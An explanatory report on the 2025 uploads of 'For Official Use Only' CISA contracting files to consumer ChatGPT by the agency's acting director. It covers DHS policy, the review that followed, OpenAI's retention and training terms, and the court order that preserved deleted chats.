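# Where CISA's "For Official Use Only" contract files went after they were uploaded to consumer ChatGPT

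## What was uploaded and what is known about it

In the summer of 2025 Madhu Gottumukkala, then acting director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), uploaded government contracting documents to OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT. CISA is the part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) that helps defend government agencies and critical infrastructure against cyberattacks. The documents were unclassified but marked "For Official Use Only". Politico first reported the uploads on 27 January 2026, in an article by John Sakellariadis that relied on four unnamed DHS officials. Nearly everything public about the uploads still comes from that article.

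Press reports say that Gottumukkala used the "public version" of ChatGPT. The phrase normally means consumer ChatGPT, used through a personal account, which in 2025 meant the Free, Plus or Pro plan. OpenAI also sells versions to businesses and governments, on different terms. Much of the argument since has been about how that difference affects who could keep the files, train a model on them or read them once they had left CISA's network.

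### The marking, the attachment and the model

For Official Use Only, or FOUO, is a marking that DHS puts on unclassified information it considers sensitive and does not want released to the public. A government-wide system called Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI) is meant to replace FOUO and similar agency markings, but DHS staff were still using both terms in 2025.

When someone attaches a file to a chat, the browser or app sends a copy to OpenAI's servers, where software extracts the text. The software can give the model all of a short file along with the user's question, but it may search a longer file and supply only the passages that look relevant. The model generates its reply from the question and the supplied text without changing its parameters, the internal numbers that determine how it responds. How long the copy stays on the server depends on OpenAI's retention rules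 and any legal duty to preserve it.

Training is a separate process that happens later. A company assembles a very large body of text, and a program repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters to improve its predictions of that text. If the text includes users' chats and files, they can leave traces in a later model that other people will use. ChatGPT can therefore answer questions about a contract without any model ever being trained on it, though the contract can still remain on OpenAI's servers for months.

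### What DHS allowed

DHS had a policy on commercial chatbots well before Gottumukkala arrived. On 24 October 2023 its chief information officer, Eric Hysen, signed a memo that encouraged staff to use them. The department would keep a list of conditionally approved tools "for use on open-source information only", meaning publicly available information, according to FedScoop's *DHS releases commercial generative AI guidance*. The list included ChatGPT, Bing Chat, Claude 2 and the image generator DALL-E 2. Hysen suggested using the tools to write first drafts that a person would then review, research public material and prepare for meetings. MeriTalk reported that staff had to get a supervisor's approval and complete training first, and had to protect department data and personal information while using the tools.

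A privacy assessment followed on 19 November 2023 (DHS, 2023). It covered general commercial tools, meaning those the department had not bought for a specific mission. The department set up a four-step process for approving each tool, and reviewers were to check several things, including its security and terms of service.

DHS built its own chatbot for nonpublic material. In *DHS's Responsible Use of Generative AI Tools*, Boyce (2024) announced DHSChat in December 2024 as a system that used the same AI technology as the commercial products but ran in a secure environment. About 19,000 headquarters employees got access, along with pilot users in ten of the department's agencies. Boyce, who directed the DHS AI Corps, also restated that staff could use ChatGPT and Claude "on publicly available information only".

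In May 2025 DHS withdrew even that permission, abruptly cutting off access to all commercial AI tools because it suspected some employees of using them improperly with sensitive data, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Reported* (2025), which summarises a Reuters investigation. By late June the change had reached the Coast Guard, which is part of DHS. Murray (2025), in *Coast Guard updates policy on using Generative AI tools*, told members to stop using commercial chatbots for work immediately and to cancel any subscriptions. Murray directed them to DHSChat and two other federal chatbots, and listed FOUO among the material DHSChat could take, up to 20 documents at a time.

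The department therefore had a chatbot cleared for documents with this marking before the uploads. There is no record of whether Gottumukkala had access to it.

### The exception and the uploads

Gottumukkala was South Dakota's chief information officer before joining CISA as deputy director in 2025, and had been its acting director since May, according to Axios' *CISA acting director shifted to new role at DHS* (2026). Politico's sources said that soon after arriving he asked CISA's information office for special permission to use ChatGPT, which the department was blocking for other employees.

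Marci McCarthy, CISA's director of public affairs, said that the acting director "was granted permission to use ChatGPT with DHS controls in place" and that the use was "short-term and limited" (Hansen, *CISA confirms acting director used ChatGPT under short term exception*). Other employees had also received temporary exceptions.

An exception of this kind establishes that Gottumukkala could use ChatGPT at work, but not which documents he could upload to it. Under the 2023 policy, even fully approved employees could enter only public information into ChatGPT, and FOUO documents are by definition not public. An exception covering these files would have had to be broader than anything the department had previously allowed its staff in general. CISA has not published the exception's terms or explained what the "DHS controls" were.

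The account of the uploads comes from the four officials, who said that none of the files were classified, that they included contracting documents marked FOUO, and that the uploads set off internal security alerts and then a department-level review. TechRepublic's *Trump's Acting Cyber Chief Allegedly Leaked Data to ChatGPT* repeats the main points. In a statement of 28 January, which Bloomberg Law's *Cyber Chief's ChatGPT Use Reveals 'Shadow AI' Risks* (2026) covered the next day, CISA acknowledged that Gottumukkala had used ChatGPT under a temporary exception. In the parts that reporters quoted, CISA neither confirmed nor denied that contracting documents were uploaded. It disputed Politico's dates and might have disputed the documents too if it could, so the lack of a denial weakly supports the officials' account.

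### July or August

The officials told Politico that CISA's cybersecurity sensors flagged the uploads in August 2025, and one official said there were several warnings in the first week of the month alone. Such sensors monitor data leaving a network and raise an alert when it looks like protected material. An alert can show that a file left the network or was on its way out, but not what happened to it afterward.

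McCarthy gave a different date, saying Gottumukkala "last used ChatGPT in mid-July 2025". IBTimes UK's *Cyber Chief Madhu Gottumukkala Caught in ChatGPT Scandal* treated this as disproving the officials' timeline. That goes too far, because the spokeswoman and the anonymous officials contradict each other and nobody has released a log that would show who is right.

Both accounts may be accurate. A warning may carry the date a system or an analyst processed it, which could be later than the upload. But two or three weeks would be a long delay for an automated alert, and the officials did not describe any delay. If files were uploaded in August, CISA is wrong about when the use ended, and it is unclear whether the exception was still in force.

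CISA was also in a separate dispute over a polygraph test in the first week of August. According to a letter published by the Office of Rep. Walkinshaw (2026), DHS suspended the security clearances of at least five career employees and one contractor on 1 August, accusing staff of misleading Gottumukkala about whether he needed to take the test. Politico reported that he failed it, which he disputes, and DHS called the test "unsanctioned". Nothing public connects Politico's sources on ChatGPT with this dispute, but the dispute is still a reason to seek the sensor records rather than rely too heavily on either side's recollection.

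The disagreement over the date makes little difference to what OpenAI held. On either date, a court order of 13 May 2025 was requiring OpenAI to keep ChatGPT data it would otherwise have deleted, and DHS had already withdrawn its general approval of ChatGPT.

### The review and Gottumukkala's departure

After the alerts, senior DHS officials led an internal review of whether the uploads had harmed government security. Gottumukkala went over the uploaded material with them. Politico's sources said that Joseph Mazzara, then acting general counsel of DHS, and Antoine McCord, its chief information officer, took part in the review. In August Gottumukkala also met CISA's chief information officer, Bob Costello, and its chief counsel, Spencer Fisher, to discuss the incident and the proper handling of FOUO material. Politico could not establish what the review concluded.

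On 5 February 2026, Senator Charles Grassley (2026), chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to Gottumukkala asking for the files, the review's findings and other records by 19 February.

Gottumukkala left the post on or around 26 February, about a week after that deadline. ABC News first reported the move. DHS made him director of strategic implementation at its headquarters, and Nick Andersen, until then CISA's top cybersecurity official, became acting director. A DHS official confirmed the changes to Nextgov/FCW (*CISA acting director moved to new DHS role*, 2026). Nextgov/FCW and Axios mentioned the uploads among the controversies of his tenure, but DHS did not give them as a reason for the move. A senior DHS official praised his "remarkable job in a thankless task" and presented the new role as part of a campaign against waste and fraud. At about the same time, Costello, who had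 taken part in the August meetings, received orders to move to another DHS job. Politico had earlier reported that Gottumukkala was involved in a first attempt to reassign Costello in January, but no published evidence links either order to the ChatGPT episode.

Since then, official scrutiny has focused mostly on the polygraph. In March 2026 five members of the House, including James Walkinshaw, asked the inspectors general of DHS and the intelligence community to investigate Gottumukkala's conduct. They asked about the failed tests, the suspended employees and the unit that DHS set up to investigate them, but not about ChatGPT. As of early December 2026 there appears to be no public reply to Grassley, no inspector general's report on the uploads and no release of the relevant records under the Freedom of Information Act.

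### What is not public

That leaves several gaps, some of which bear directly on where the files went.

- Nobody has released the files or described them beyond "contracting documents". The phrase could cover a draft notice that the agency was about to publish anyway, or a company's confidential prices, and the possible harm is very different in the two cases.
- Their number is unknown. Some coverage says "at least four", occasionally with Grassley's letter as the authority, but Grassley gave no count. Four is the number of officials who spoke to Politico, so someone may simply have confused the two. Without a better origin the figure is not usable.
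- The type of account is unconfirmed. "Public version" points to consumer ChatGPT, but neither CISA nor OpenAI has said which plan Gottumukkala was on, or whether the account was personal or one that the agency had arranged.
- The account's settings are unknown too. A consumer user could switch off training use, or open a Temporary Chat, a mode that stays out of the user's history and that OpenAI does not train on. Nor is it known whether Gottumukkala deleted the chats afterwards. These details matter more than any others for tracing the files, because OpenAI's treatment of a consumer chat depended on them.
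- CISA has not disclosed the scope of the exception: how long it ran, what guidance came with it, and whether it mentioned documents with the FOUO marking at all.
- DHS has not published the review's conclusion. It has also not said whether anyone asked OpenAI to remove the files, which was another of Grassley's questions.

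## Three views of how serious the uploads were

Commentators disagree about what would make the uploads serious. Some fear that ChatGPT could reveal the documents' contents to strangers. CISA responds that Gottumukkala had permission and used the tool only briefly, and nobody has publicly shown that any harm followed. Others consider sending such files to an outside company a leak in itself, regardless of who reads them later, and the Interior Department has since written that idea into its policy.

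### The files could reach other users

The fear that the contract files could reach other ChatGPT users goes back to a sentence in Politico's *Trump’s acting cyber chief uploaded sensitive files into a public version* (2026). Politico wrote that anyone who uploads material to the public version of ChatGPT shares it with OpenAI, "meaning it can be used to help answer prompts from other users". It credited OpenAI for its figure of more than 700 million active users, but it gave no source for the claim about other users' prompts and did not explain how a contract would get from one person's chat into another's.

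The most likely way for the text to reach other users is through training. If OpenAI trained a later model on the file, that model might memorize some of the text and repeat it when somebody asked a related question. Each step could be improbable for any one document, but the risk would still deserve attention because so many people use ChatGPT. Someone who wanted to know about CISA's suppliers could also keep asking instead of relying on luck.

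The training step is well supported. A study of AI developers' privacy policies, led by Jennifer King of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, found that six leading US companies feed users' inputs back into their models, and only some let consumers opt out (Stanford University, 2025). King warned that sensitive information shared with ChatGPT or its rivals "may be collected and used for training". The finding concerns what goes into the models, and a stranger would still have to get the information back out.

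The National Archives had expressed the same fear long before the uploads, and in stronger terms. In *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a notice to all staff, chief information officer Sheena Burrell told them never to use the agency's information with chatbots and wrote that information they entered "will be incorporated into other responses". In May 2024 the agency blocked ChatGPT on its computers and phones. It told staff by email that ChatGPT puts users' input into other responses "with no limitations", according to 404 Media's *National Archives Bans Employee Use of ChatGPT* (2024). Keith Day, the chief information security officer, wrote that sensitive data would join a "living data set without the ability to have it removed or purged", according to Federal News Network.

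Day relied on "various media reports" of personal and company information showing up in ChatGPT and similar services, and named no particular case in the quoted passages. The phrase "living data set" also suggests that ChatGPT consults a common pool as it answers, but one user's file would have to be included in a later round of training before it could affect a model that others use. The Archives' statements are therefore better evidence of how a federal agency understood the risk than of what the software does.

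Other outlets altered Politico's claim as they repeated it. Whittaker (2026), in TechCrunch's *Trump's acting cybersecurity chief uploaded sensitive government docs to ChatGPT*, added the missing step that the model can train on the documents, "potentially allowing its contents to be shared with others". SC Media's *CISA acting director reportedly uploaded sensitive documents to ChatGPT* shortened that version but kept "potentially". Notebookcheck's *US cybersecurity chief uploads confidential documents to ChatGPT* weakened the claim, saying this "can theoretically" happen. TechRepublic wrote only that OpenAI may use uploads to help improve its responses to other users, which could be true even if no text from the contracts appeared in anyone's chat. TechRepublic also raised the number of users to 800 million.

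The entertainment site We Got This Covered hedged least, telling readers that OpenAI can use an upload to train the model and answer questions from those 700 million people. Da Costa, in *U.S. Acting Cyber Chief Uploaded Sensitive Files to ChatGPT*, also exaggerated by calling the files classified, which all four of Politico's officials had ruled out. TRT World's *Trump's acting cyber chief uploads sensitive files to public ChatGPT* (2026) left out the claim about other users. None of these outlets offered new evidence that the files could reach anyone, so the number of articles repeating the claim does not make it more likely to be true.

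### The use was authorised and nobody has shown harm

CISA has defended Gottumukkala's use of ChatGPT without discussing the documents. Its spokeswoman, Marci McCarthy, told Politico that he had permission, that his use was brief and that "DHS controls" were in place. She also said that CISA was committed to using AI to modernise government, in line with an executive order from President Trump, and that it still blocked ChatGPT by default.

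There is a reasonable case that the uploads were not very serious. The files were unclassified, CISA said Gottumukkala's exception to use ChatGPT was temporary, and senior officials reviewed the material with him after the alerts. Even the official who told Politico that he "abused" his access agreed that CISA had granted it, though under pressure. No published account identifies an outsider who has seen the files. ITPro's *CISA’s interim chief uploaded sensitive documents to a public version of ChatGPT*, an article otherwise full of warnings, noted that the episode had had no serious ramifications.

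How well the files were protected depends on what McCarthy meant by "controls", which is unclear from the public documents found so far. The word could refer to account settings. Someone at CISA might have turned off training on Gottumukkala's chats before he started, told him to use Temporary Chat, or arranged an account on business terms. This is the only possible meaning that would have limited what OpenAI could do with the files once it had them.

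McCarthy may instead have meant the sensors on CISA's network. Politico said their warnings were meant to stop theft or accidental disclosure, but the officials said the files were uploaded anyway. Sensors that raise an alarm without blocking the transfer help the department quickly find out what was uploaded, but they don't affect the copy on OpenAI's servers.

A third possibility is that the controls were conditions of use, such as training or written rules. DHS had relied on these before. MeriTalk reported that the department's 2023 privacy assessment described one risk as "partially mitigated" because staff had to take training and follow its rules of behaviour for generative AI. The General Services Administration also set conditions. According to Federal News Network, it blocked public chatbots in June 2023 but allowed exceptions for purposes such as research, under which staff still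 could not enter nonpublic data. If CISA's exception carried a similar condition, the "controls" would have been a rule that Gottumukkala broke by uploading FOUO documents, which would hurt the agency's defence.

The phrase "DHS controls" fits the department's own sensors or rules slightly better than an OpenAI setting, but this is weak evidence. Grassley asked for any guidance Gottumukkala had received. He also asked for the "short-term and limited" scope of Gottumukkala's use and its "actual scope". The answers would show whether CISA's approval covered the files.

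CISA has said only that Gottumukkala was allowed to use ChatGPT. Some critics have read that permission too broadly. Public Citizen's *CISA Leadership’s ChatGPT Security Lapse Demands Public Hearing*, for example, described him as "authorized to upload" the FOUO material.

The lack of proven harm is also weaker evidence than it may seem, because DHS has published none of the files, sensor records or review results it holds. Outsiders have therefore had little chance to find any harm. Politico's four officials said none of the files were classified. ITPro attributed this to the review instead, which could make it look like a partial clearance. In a letter of 11 June 2026 about a different security lapse at CISA, Grassley still wrote that the former acting director "may have exposed" sensitive information.

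### The upload was itself the leak

Interior's policy states this position with unusual precision. In *Policy on Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI)*, which took effect on 18 February 2026, McMaster, the department's chief AI officer, defined a data leak as sharing or processing data "outside of an approved trust boundary". McMaster compared a trust boundary to a security fence that manages access to data. Chatbots that the department licenses and runs in its own managed systems are generally inside a private trust boundary, but personal accounts with a chatbot company, free or paid, are not.

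By this definition, a leak happens as soon as an outside company's server receives a sensitive file. McMaster mentioned unauthorised access as a risk that a leak creates, so a leak can occur even if nobody reads the file. Opting out of training or paying for a Plus or Pro plan would make no difference. The policy's examples of sensitive data include "procurement-sensitive materials" and CUI, and it allows staff to use such data only with tools inside an approved boundary.

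This definition is practical because an agency can often detect a file leaving its network but cannot watch what happens to it on a company's servers. If a leak required proof that a stranger had read the file, the agency could seldom establish one. Carl Wearn, an analyst at the security company Mimecast, made a similar point to ITPro. He said that once someone enters a contract into a public AI model, "control is lost in seconds", and there is often no clear way to get the data back. Mimecast has a commercial reason to stress this problem because it sells protection against it, but Wearn's point about control does not depend on whether other users can see the data.

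DHS seems to have worked on a similar principle. Politico reported that the department configured DHSChat to keep queries and documents from leaving federal networks. It also reported that DHS policy requires security officials to investigate the cause and effect of any exposure of FOUO material and then consider discipline. One official said the penalties could range from retraining to the loss of a security clearance. Under such a policy, exposure alone triggers an investigation, which then tries to establish, among other things, how much harm was done.

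People who take this view can also accept that CISA authorised the use of ChatGPT. Freestone (2026) argued in *CISA's ChatGPT Incident Exposes a Bigger AI Governance Problem* that approving a tool "is not the same as governing every action performed through it". The Department of Health and Human Services drew the same distinction when it planned to offer ChatGPT across all its divisions but still prohibited staff from entering procurement-sensitive information or CUI (HHS, 2025). Chris Hutchins, a data consultant interviewed by Breen in *Cybersecurity Chief's AI Slip Sparks Federal Security Review*, called the episode "a problem of governance and workflows" and not an AI problem. J.B. Branch of Public Citizen also blamed failures of procurement and governance, but considered the upload "a fireable offense" for someone in Gottumukkala's position.

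Interior's definition is a limited guide to this case because it does not bind DHS and came about half a year after the uploads. It is also unclear whether the "contracting documents" were procurement-sensitive in Interior's sense. Much also depends on the word "approved". If CISA's exception had expressly cleared this ChatGPT account for FOUO material, its defenders could argue that the files never left an approved boundary, although it would have been remarkable for CISA to approve that.

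The definition also covers any document the agency treated as sensitive at the time, whether harmless or damaging. Judging how serious a leak was therefore requires knowing what the documents contained and who could access them.

### Where the views part

More than one of these views can be correct. Gottumukkala could have broken the rules by uploading the files even if no other user could see them, and CISA could have authorised something that put the files at risk. The table sets out what would have to be true for each view to be correct.

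| Question | Other users could see the files | The use was authorised and harmless | The upload was the leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could OpenAI train a model on the files? | Yes | Preferably no, because the "controls" prevented it | Either answer will do |
| Could a later model repeat their text to someone else? | Yes, at least occasionally | No, or so rarely that the risk is negligible | Either answer will do |
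| Did the exception cover FOUO documents? | Either answer will do | Yes | No |
| Did the files contain anything that could hurt the government or a company? | Yes, or it would hardly matter who saw them | No, or very little | Either answer will do for calling it a leak, but a serious leak needs a yes |
| Does a leak require an unauthorised reader? | Not necessarily, but the main danger is that there will be one | Yes | No |

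CISA could answer the question about the exception by publishing its terms. Outsiders can investigate the questions about training and repetition without seeing the files, because the answers depend on OpenAI's rules and on how models store text.

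## What OpenAI's consumer terms let it keep and train on

If Gottumukkala used a personal ChatGPT account and kept the default settings, OpenAI could keep the contract files for as long as they stayed in the account and train models on them. It reserved these rights in its terms of use, privacy policy and help pages. OpenAI has since rewritten many of the help pages, so the rules on its website in December 2026 sometimes differ from those that applied to files uploaded in July or August 2025.

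### The agreement behind a personal account

OpenAI's Terms of Use, effective 11 December 2024, still governed personal accounts that summer (OpenAI, 2024). Users kept ownership of whatever they typed or uploaded, but OpenAI could use it to "provide, maintain, develop, and improve" its services, comply with the law, enforce its policies and keep the services safe. The terms did not require OpenAI to keep users' material confidential.

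Users also had to promise that they had "all rights, licenses, and permissions needed" to supply the material, and the terms did not require OpenAI to check. If CISA's exception did not cover FOUO documents, Gottumukkala would have made that promise without authority.

The privacy policy offered somewhat more protection. OpenAI's *Korea privacy policy* (2025), dated 27 June, is in English and has a section on US state laws, so the US edition of the time was probably similar. In it, OpenAI listed the kinds of recipients it might disclose personal data to, such as its suppliers and government authorities, and promised "commercially reasonable" security measures. But the policy covered personal data, and a contract may contain little of that beyond a few names and phone numbers. OpenAI also stated in its terms of use that the privacy policy was not part of its agreement with the user.

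If someone registered with an employer's email address, OpenAI could move the account into the employer's business account after notifying the user, and an administrator there could then see the chats. Nobody has said which address Gottumukkala used.

### How long OpenAI could keep a file

OpenAI's June 2025 policy set no fixed retention period for ordinary chats. The company would keep personal data for as long as it needed to provide the service, or for "other legitimate business purposes" such as security and legal disputes. In practice, a chat stayed until the user deleted it. A user described the same practice in *How Long Does ChatGPT Remember My Data?*, a March 2025 post on OpenAI's community forum.

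In *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands*, OpenAI's chief operating officer wrote that a chat deleted from a Free account, or from a paid Plus or Pro account, disappeared from the user's view immediately (Lightcap, 2025). OpenAI then scheduled the chat for permanent deletion within 30 days, unless it had to keep it for legal or security reasons.

Under OpenAI's *File Uploads FAQ*, which was still online in June 2026, ChatGPT kept an attached file for as long as the conversation it belonged to, and OpenAI deleted the file within 30 days of the user deleting that conversation. Under a separate rule, OpenAI kept files that ChatGPT processed with its data analysis tool for a period that varied by plan, but the FAQ does not give its length.

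The conversation could also contain parts of the contract. OpenAI's *How do I delete files I upload?* says that the passages ChatGPT takes from a file to answer a question remain accessible to the user for the life of the conversation. The user therefore had to delete the chat to remove both the file and the passages. Archiving a chat only hides it, and OpenAI's current help page, *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, confirms that archived chats are kept as long as unarchived ones.

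Even deleting the chats quickly might not have removed everything. OpenAI can keep deleted chats for legal or security reasons, or if it has already de-identified them, meaning separated them from the account they came from. That summer, the preservation order of 13 May legally required OpenAI to keep deleted chats. OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026) gives content banned for breaking its usage policies as an example of the security exception, but nothing suggests that OpenAI banned the contract files.

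OpenAI changed how it keeps uploaded files on 24 March 2026, when it began giving Plus, Pro and Business subscribers a Library that saves their uploads automatically, according to IDM's *OpenAI Moves Beyond Chat with ChatGPT File Library*. Free accounts now have it too. Deleting a chat leaves the file in Library, so the user has to delete it there separately, according to OpenAI's *Using Library to manage files in ChatGPT*. In some accounts, the file then goes to a "Recently deleted" folder, where the user can still restore it. Once the user deletes the file, OpenAI schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days, with the same exceptions as for chats.

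OpenAI introduced Library more than seven months after the uploads. If Gottumukkala deleted his chats in the summer of 2025, he would not have left a Library copy behind. If he never deleted them, the contracts could still be in his account, since saved chats have no expiration date under the ordinary rules. It is unclear whether OpenAI added files from older chats to Library at launch. The help page describes only saving files that people upload or create.

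### What Temporary Chat would have changed

Users could keep a conversation out of their chat history by starting it as a Temporary Chat. In the June 2025 policy, OpenAI said it would keep these chats for up to 30 days "for safety purposes". A late 2025 version of OpenAI's *Temporary Chat FAQ* adds that the company would not use them to improve its models. In these chats, ChatGPT could not draw on the user's earlier conversations, but it still followed any standing instructions the user had set.

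Temporary Chat was the most protective option in an ordinary personal account. It kept the contract out of training, and the user did not have to remember to delete anything. But the file still went to OpenAI's servers, where a copy could stay for up to a month. Under the 2026 privacy policy, OpenAI can keep a Temporary Chat longer for safety or legal reasons.

In late August 2026, OpenAI began letting users choose a personalised Temporary Chat, which can read what ChatGPT already remembers about them but cannot add to it. Notebookcheck pointed out that OpenAI may keep the 30-day safety copy of either version. Users can now also save a Temporary Chat as a regular chat. Its files may then go into Library, and OpenAI can train on the conversation if the account's training setting is on.

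### Training was on unless the user turned it off

OpenAI trains on consumer chats by default. TechRadar's *Your ChatGPT data automatically trains its AI models* reported this default for free and Plus accounts in early 2025, and OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT* now lists it for Free, Plus and Pro. Users can switch off the setting, called "Improve the model for everyone", without losing their chat history.

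The default setting allowed training on uploaded files as well as typed questions. In its June 2025 policy, OpenAI defined "Content" to include files and reserved the right to use it to train the models behind ChatGPT. If the contracts were uploaded under the default setting, OpenAI was allowed to train on them but may not have done so. Its public documents do not give the share of eligible chats that end up in training, or how long after a conversation this happens.

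OpenAI promises in *How your data is used to improve model performance* that after a user opts out of training, "new conversations will not be used to train our models". It makes no such promise about older conversations. Opting out also doesn't delete saved chats.

The date when training was switched off, if it ever was, could therefore matter a great deal. If Gottumukkala uploaded a contract in July with training on, and someone at CISA switched it off after the security alerts in August, the July conversation would have remained eligible for training. Deleting the chat might have prevented that, but only if OpenAI had not already taken a de-identified copy. If the "DHS controls" that CISA's spokeswoman mentioned included an opt-out, CISA would need to show that it was in place before the first upload.

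Users who have opted out of training can still release a conversation by rating an answer. If they click the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button under a reply, OpenAI may train on "the entire conversation associated with that feedback". Someone who attached a contract, asked for a summary and clicked thumbs up could make the whole exchange available for training, quite possibly without realizing that the click affected the contract.

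This rule may not have applied in the same form in 2025. The help page included the paragraph about ratings by June 2026, but a version of the text that OpenAI dated 13 March 2026 does not. The two versions come from different parts of OpenAI's website, so the difference may only reflect how the company maintained them. The terms in force at the time of the uploads let OpenAI use feedback "without restriction". This probably covered the rating itself, but the terms did not state that a rating released the rest of the conversation.

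OpenAI now makes another exception for people it admits to its Trusted Access programmes, which support more sensitive work. During sessions in one of these, Daybreak, it may train on the content to improve its safeguards against cyber misuse, even if the user has opted out. This could matter to a cybersecurity official using a personal account today, but there is no indication that it played any part in the 2025 uploads.

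### Whether the privacy filter would remove a contract

In an overview of its practices as of August 2025, OpenAI (2025) wrote that it separates chats from users' accounts and filters out identifying information before training on them, "so that training data is not linked to individuals". It also described a tool called Privacy Filter, which detects and masks personal information in training data. TokenFeed, summarising a later OpenAI guide, reported that the company runs this tool on users' conversations as well as public data. That article is muddled about whether training is on by default, so it is not a strong source on the details.

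OpenAI later released a version of Privacy Filter that anyone can run, and listed eight categories it is designed to catch: people's names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers and secrets such as passwords. The software labels each part of a text that fits a category. It can then replace those parts with markers, leaving the rest unchanged.

OpenAI's example is an email about a product launch. The tool masked the sender's and recipient's names and contact details, the launch date and a project file number. It kept the subject line, "Q2 Planning Follow-Up", and the statement that a launch was on the schedule, so a reader could still tell what the business was planning.

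The filter would probably treat a contract much the same way. In the invented sentence "Jane Smith accepted Northfield's bid of $4 million to monitor the agency's email servers," it would likely mask "Jane Smith". None of the eight categories covers the company, the price or the work, which could be exactly what the agency wanted to protect. If the sentence began "The agency accepted", the filter might have nothing to mask.

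The filter would be more likely to remove some other sensitive details. A password in an attachment would count as a secret, a supplier's bank details would count as an account number, and the filter might treat a contract number as an account number too, as it did with the project file. But OpenAI designed the filter to tell public information from private, so it might leave in the name of an official who signed a contract as part of their job.

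The tool seems to be good at its intended task, and found about 98% of the personal information in a standard test. OpenAI warns that it can miss unusual identifiers and is not an anonymisation tool. The larger problem for CISA is that the commercial terms in a contract would remain even if the tool found every name. OpenAI uses a fine-tuned version internally that may catch more than the public one, and the version it had in August 2025 may have differed from both. But OpenAI describes the filtering mainly in terms of personal data, and mentions no step that looks for markings such as FOUO.

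Separating a chat from its account does not help much either. This removes the link to Gottumukkala, but the contract itself would normally still name the agency and the supplier. De-identification could also make the contract harder to delete. Under OpenAI's 2026 privacy policy, deletion does not cover data the company has already de-identified "when you allow us to use your Content to improve our models", so the exception depends on the training setting, at least in the current wording. In 2025 OpenAI also promised not to try to re-identify such data unless the law required it. If DHS had asked for the files back after OpenAI had made a de-identified copy, the company might have been able to delete the original chat but not to find the copy.

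The chance that a later model would memorize text from the files also depends on where in training OpenAI uses people's chats. OpenAI's August 2025 overview described the main training material as public data and data from partners. It mentioned users when describing a later stage, in which human feedback guides how the model responds. OpenAI did not explain at which stage an attached file would enter.

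### Who at OpenAI could read a chat

Training is not the only way for someone else to see a file. On its current help page about consumer data, OpenAI gives four reasons for which authorised staff and outside service providers may look at users' content:

- to investigate abuse or a security incident;
- to help a user who has contacted support, or to fix a problem with the product;
- to deal with legal matters;
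- to improve the models, unless the user has opted out.

Opting out of training removes only the last reason. A person could still read a contract in an account with training switched off if it came up in an abuse investigation or a legal dispute. The limits were tighter for Temporary Chats, at least by late 2025, when OpenAI told users it would review them only to monitor for abuse.

OpenAI sends selected content to some of its service providers, which are separate companies, for safety work and for data annotation, in which people label examples for use in training. It requires them to keep the material confidential and says it shares the minimum necessary. OpenAI and its providers store content in the United States and other countries. The June 2025 policy already mentioned servers in "various jurisdictions" and suppliers that handled support and safety monitoring, but it did not set out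 the four reasons.

There is no evidence that anyone at OpenAI or a supplier opened the contract files. OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users, so its staff can read only a tiny share of chats, and the chance that they read any ordinary one is presumably low. OpenAI now says that it logs all access to user content. If it already did so in 2025, it should be able to tell DHS whether an employee or contractor looked at these chats.

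On the same help page OpenAI asks people not to enter "sensitive information that you would not want reviewed or used".

### What each setting allowed

The setting Gottumukkala used at CISA is unknown, and he may have used different settings for different files. The account's records could probably show which he used, because regular chats stay in the history, unlike Temporary Chats.

The table below assumes a personal account. It uses OpenAI's published rules from summer 2025, except for ratings and staff access, which are based on later help pages. It leaves out the court order that overrode the usual deletion dates that summer.

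| Setting | What OpenAI could keep | What it could train on | When a person could read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default, with training on | The chat and file until the user deleted them, then for up to 30 days. Legal or security reasons could extend this, and a de-identified copy could remain. | The whole conversation, including the file | For any of the four reasons |
| Opted out before the upload | The chat and file for the same periods. Under the 2026 wording, there should be no de-identified training copy unless the user rated an answer. | Nothing, unless the user rated an answer | For abuse or security investigations, support and product problems, or legal matters |
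| Opted out after the upload | The same as under the default for earlier chats | Earlier conversations, but not new ones unless the user rated an answer | For the same three reasons. OpenAI does not specify whether staff may still read earlier chats to improve its models. |
| Temporary Chat | A copy for up to 30 days, or longer for safety or legal reasons | Nothing while the chat stayed temporary | To monitor for abuse, under the late 2025 rules |

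## The court order that kept deleted ChatGPT data in summer 2025

If anyone deleted Gottumukkala's ChatGPT conversations soon after the uploads, OpenAI would normally have purged them within 30 days. But in July and August 2025, an order from a federal court in New York required the company to keep deleted ChatGPT data as possible evidence in a copyright case. The data it kept that summer is apparently still in storage.

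### Why a copyright case affected deleted chats

The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 for using its articles to train ChatGPT, and other publishers followed. The publishers also allege that ChatGPT reproduces their articles for its users, so they wanted records of users' conversations. They argued that someone who used ChatGPT to get around a paywall might delete the conversation to hide it. OpenAI replied in its objection of 3 June 2025 that the publishers had no evidence of anyone doing this.

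Ona Wang, the magistrate judge who handles disputes over evidence in the case, refused a request for "wholesale preservation" in January 2025. In her *Order* (2025) of 13 May, she noted that OpenAI still had not said whether it would set deleted data aside voluntarily. She directed the company to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted" from then on, even if a user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law required it. She thought it was too early to weigh the burden on OpenAI, according to Maatman, Donoho and Ryan in *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*.

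OpenAI appealed to the district judge, Sidney Stein, who left the order in place on 26 June. He called it a "permissible inference" that some users would want to delete chats because they were infringing copyright, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025).

The order made no exception for government documents. If DHS had asked OpenAI in August to delete the conversations, OpenAI would have had to keep any data the order covered unless the court allowed the deletion.

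### Which accounts it covered

Lightcap told users that the order applied to ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team. It also applied to the API, except for customers with a "zero data retention" agreement, under which OpenAI never stores their prompts or the replies. Enterprise and Edu were exempt. The order therefore covered every plan that "public version" would normally describe.

The order also required OpenAI to keep Temporary Chat conversations, according to VentureBeat's *Sam Altman calls for AI privilege as OpenAI clarifies court order*. Users who chose this mode that summer could no longer count on OpenAI deleting its copy after a month.

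Preserving a chat did not make it available for training. Lightcap wrote that users' settings still determined whether their chats could be used that way, and that OpenAI could use the preserved data only to meet legal obligations.

### Working out the dates

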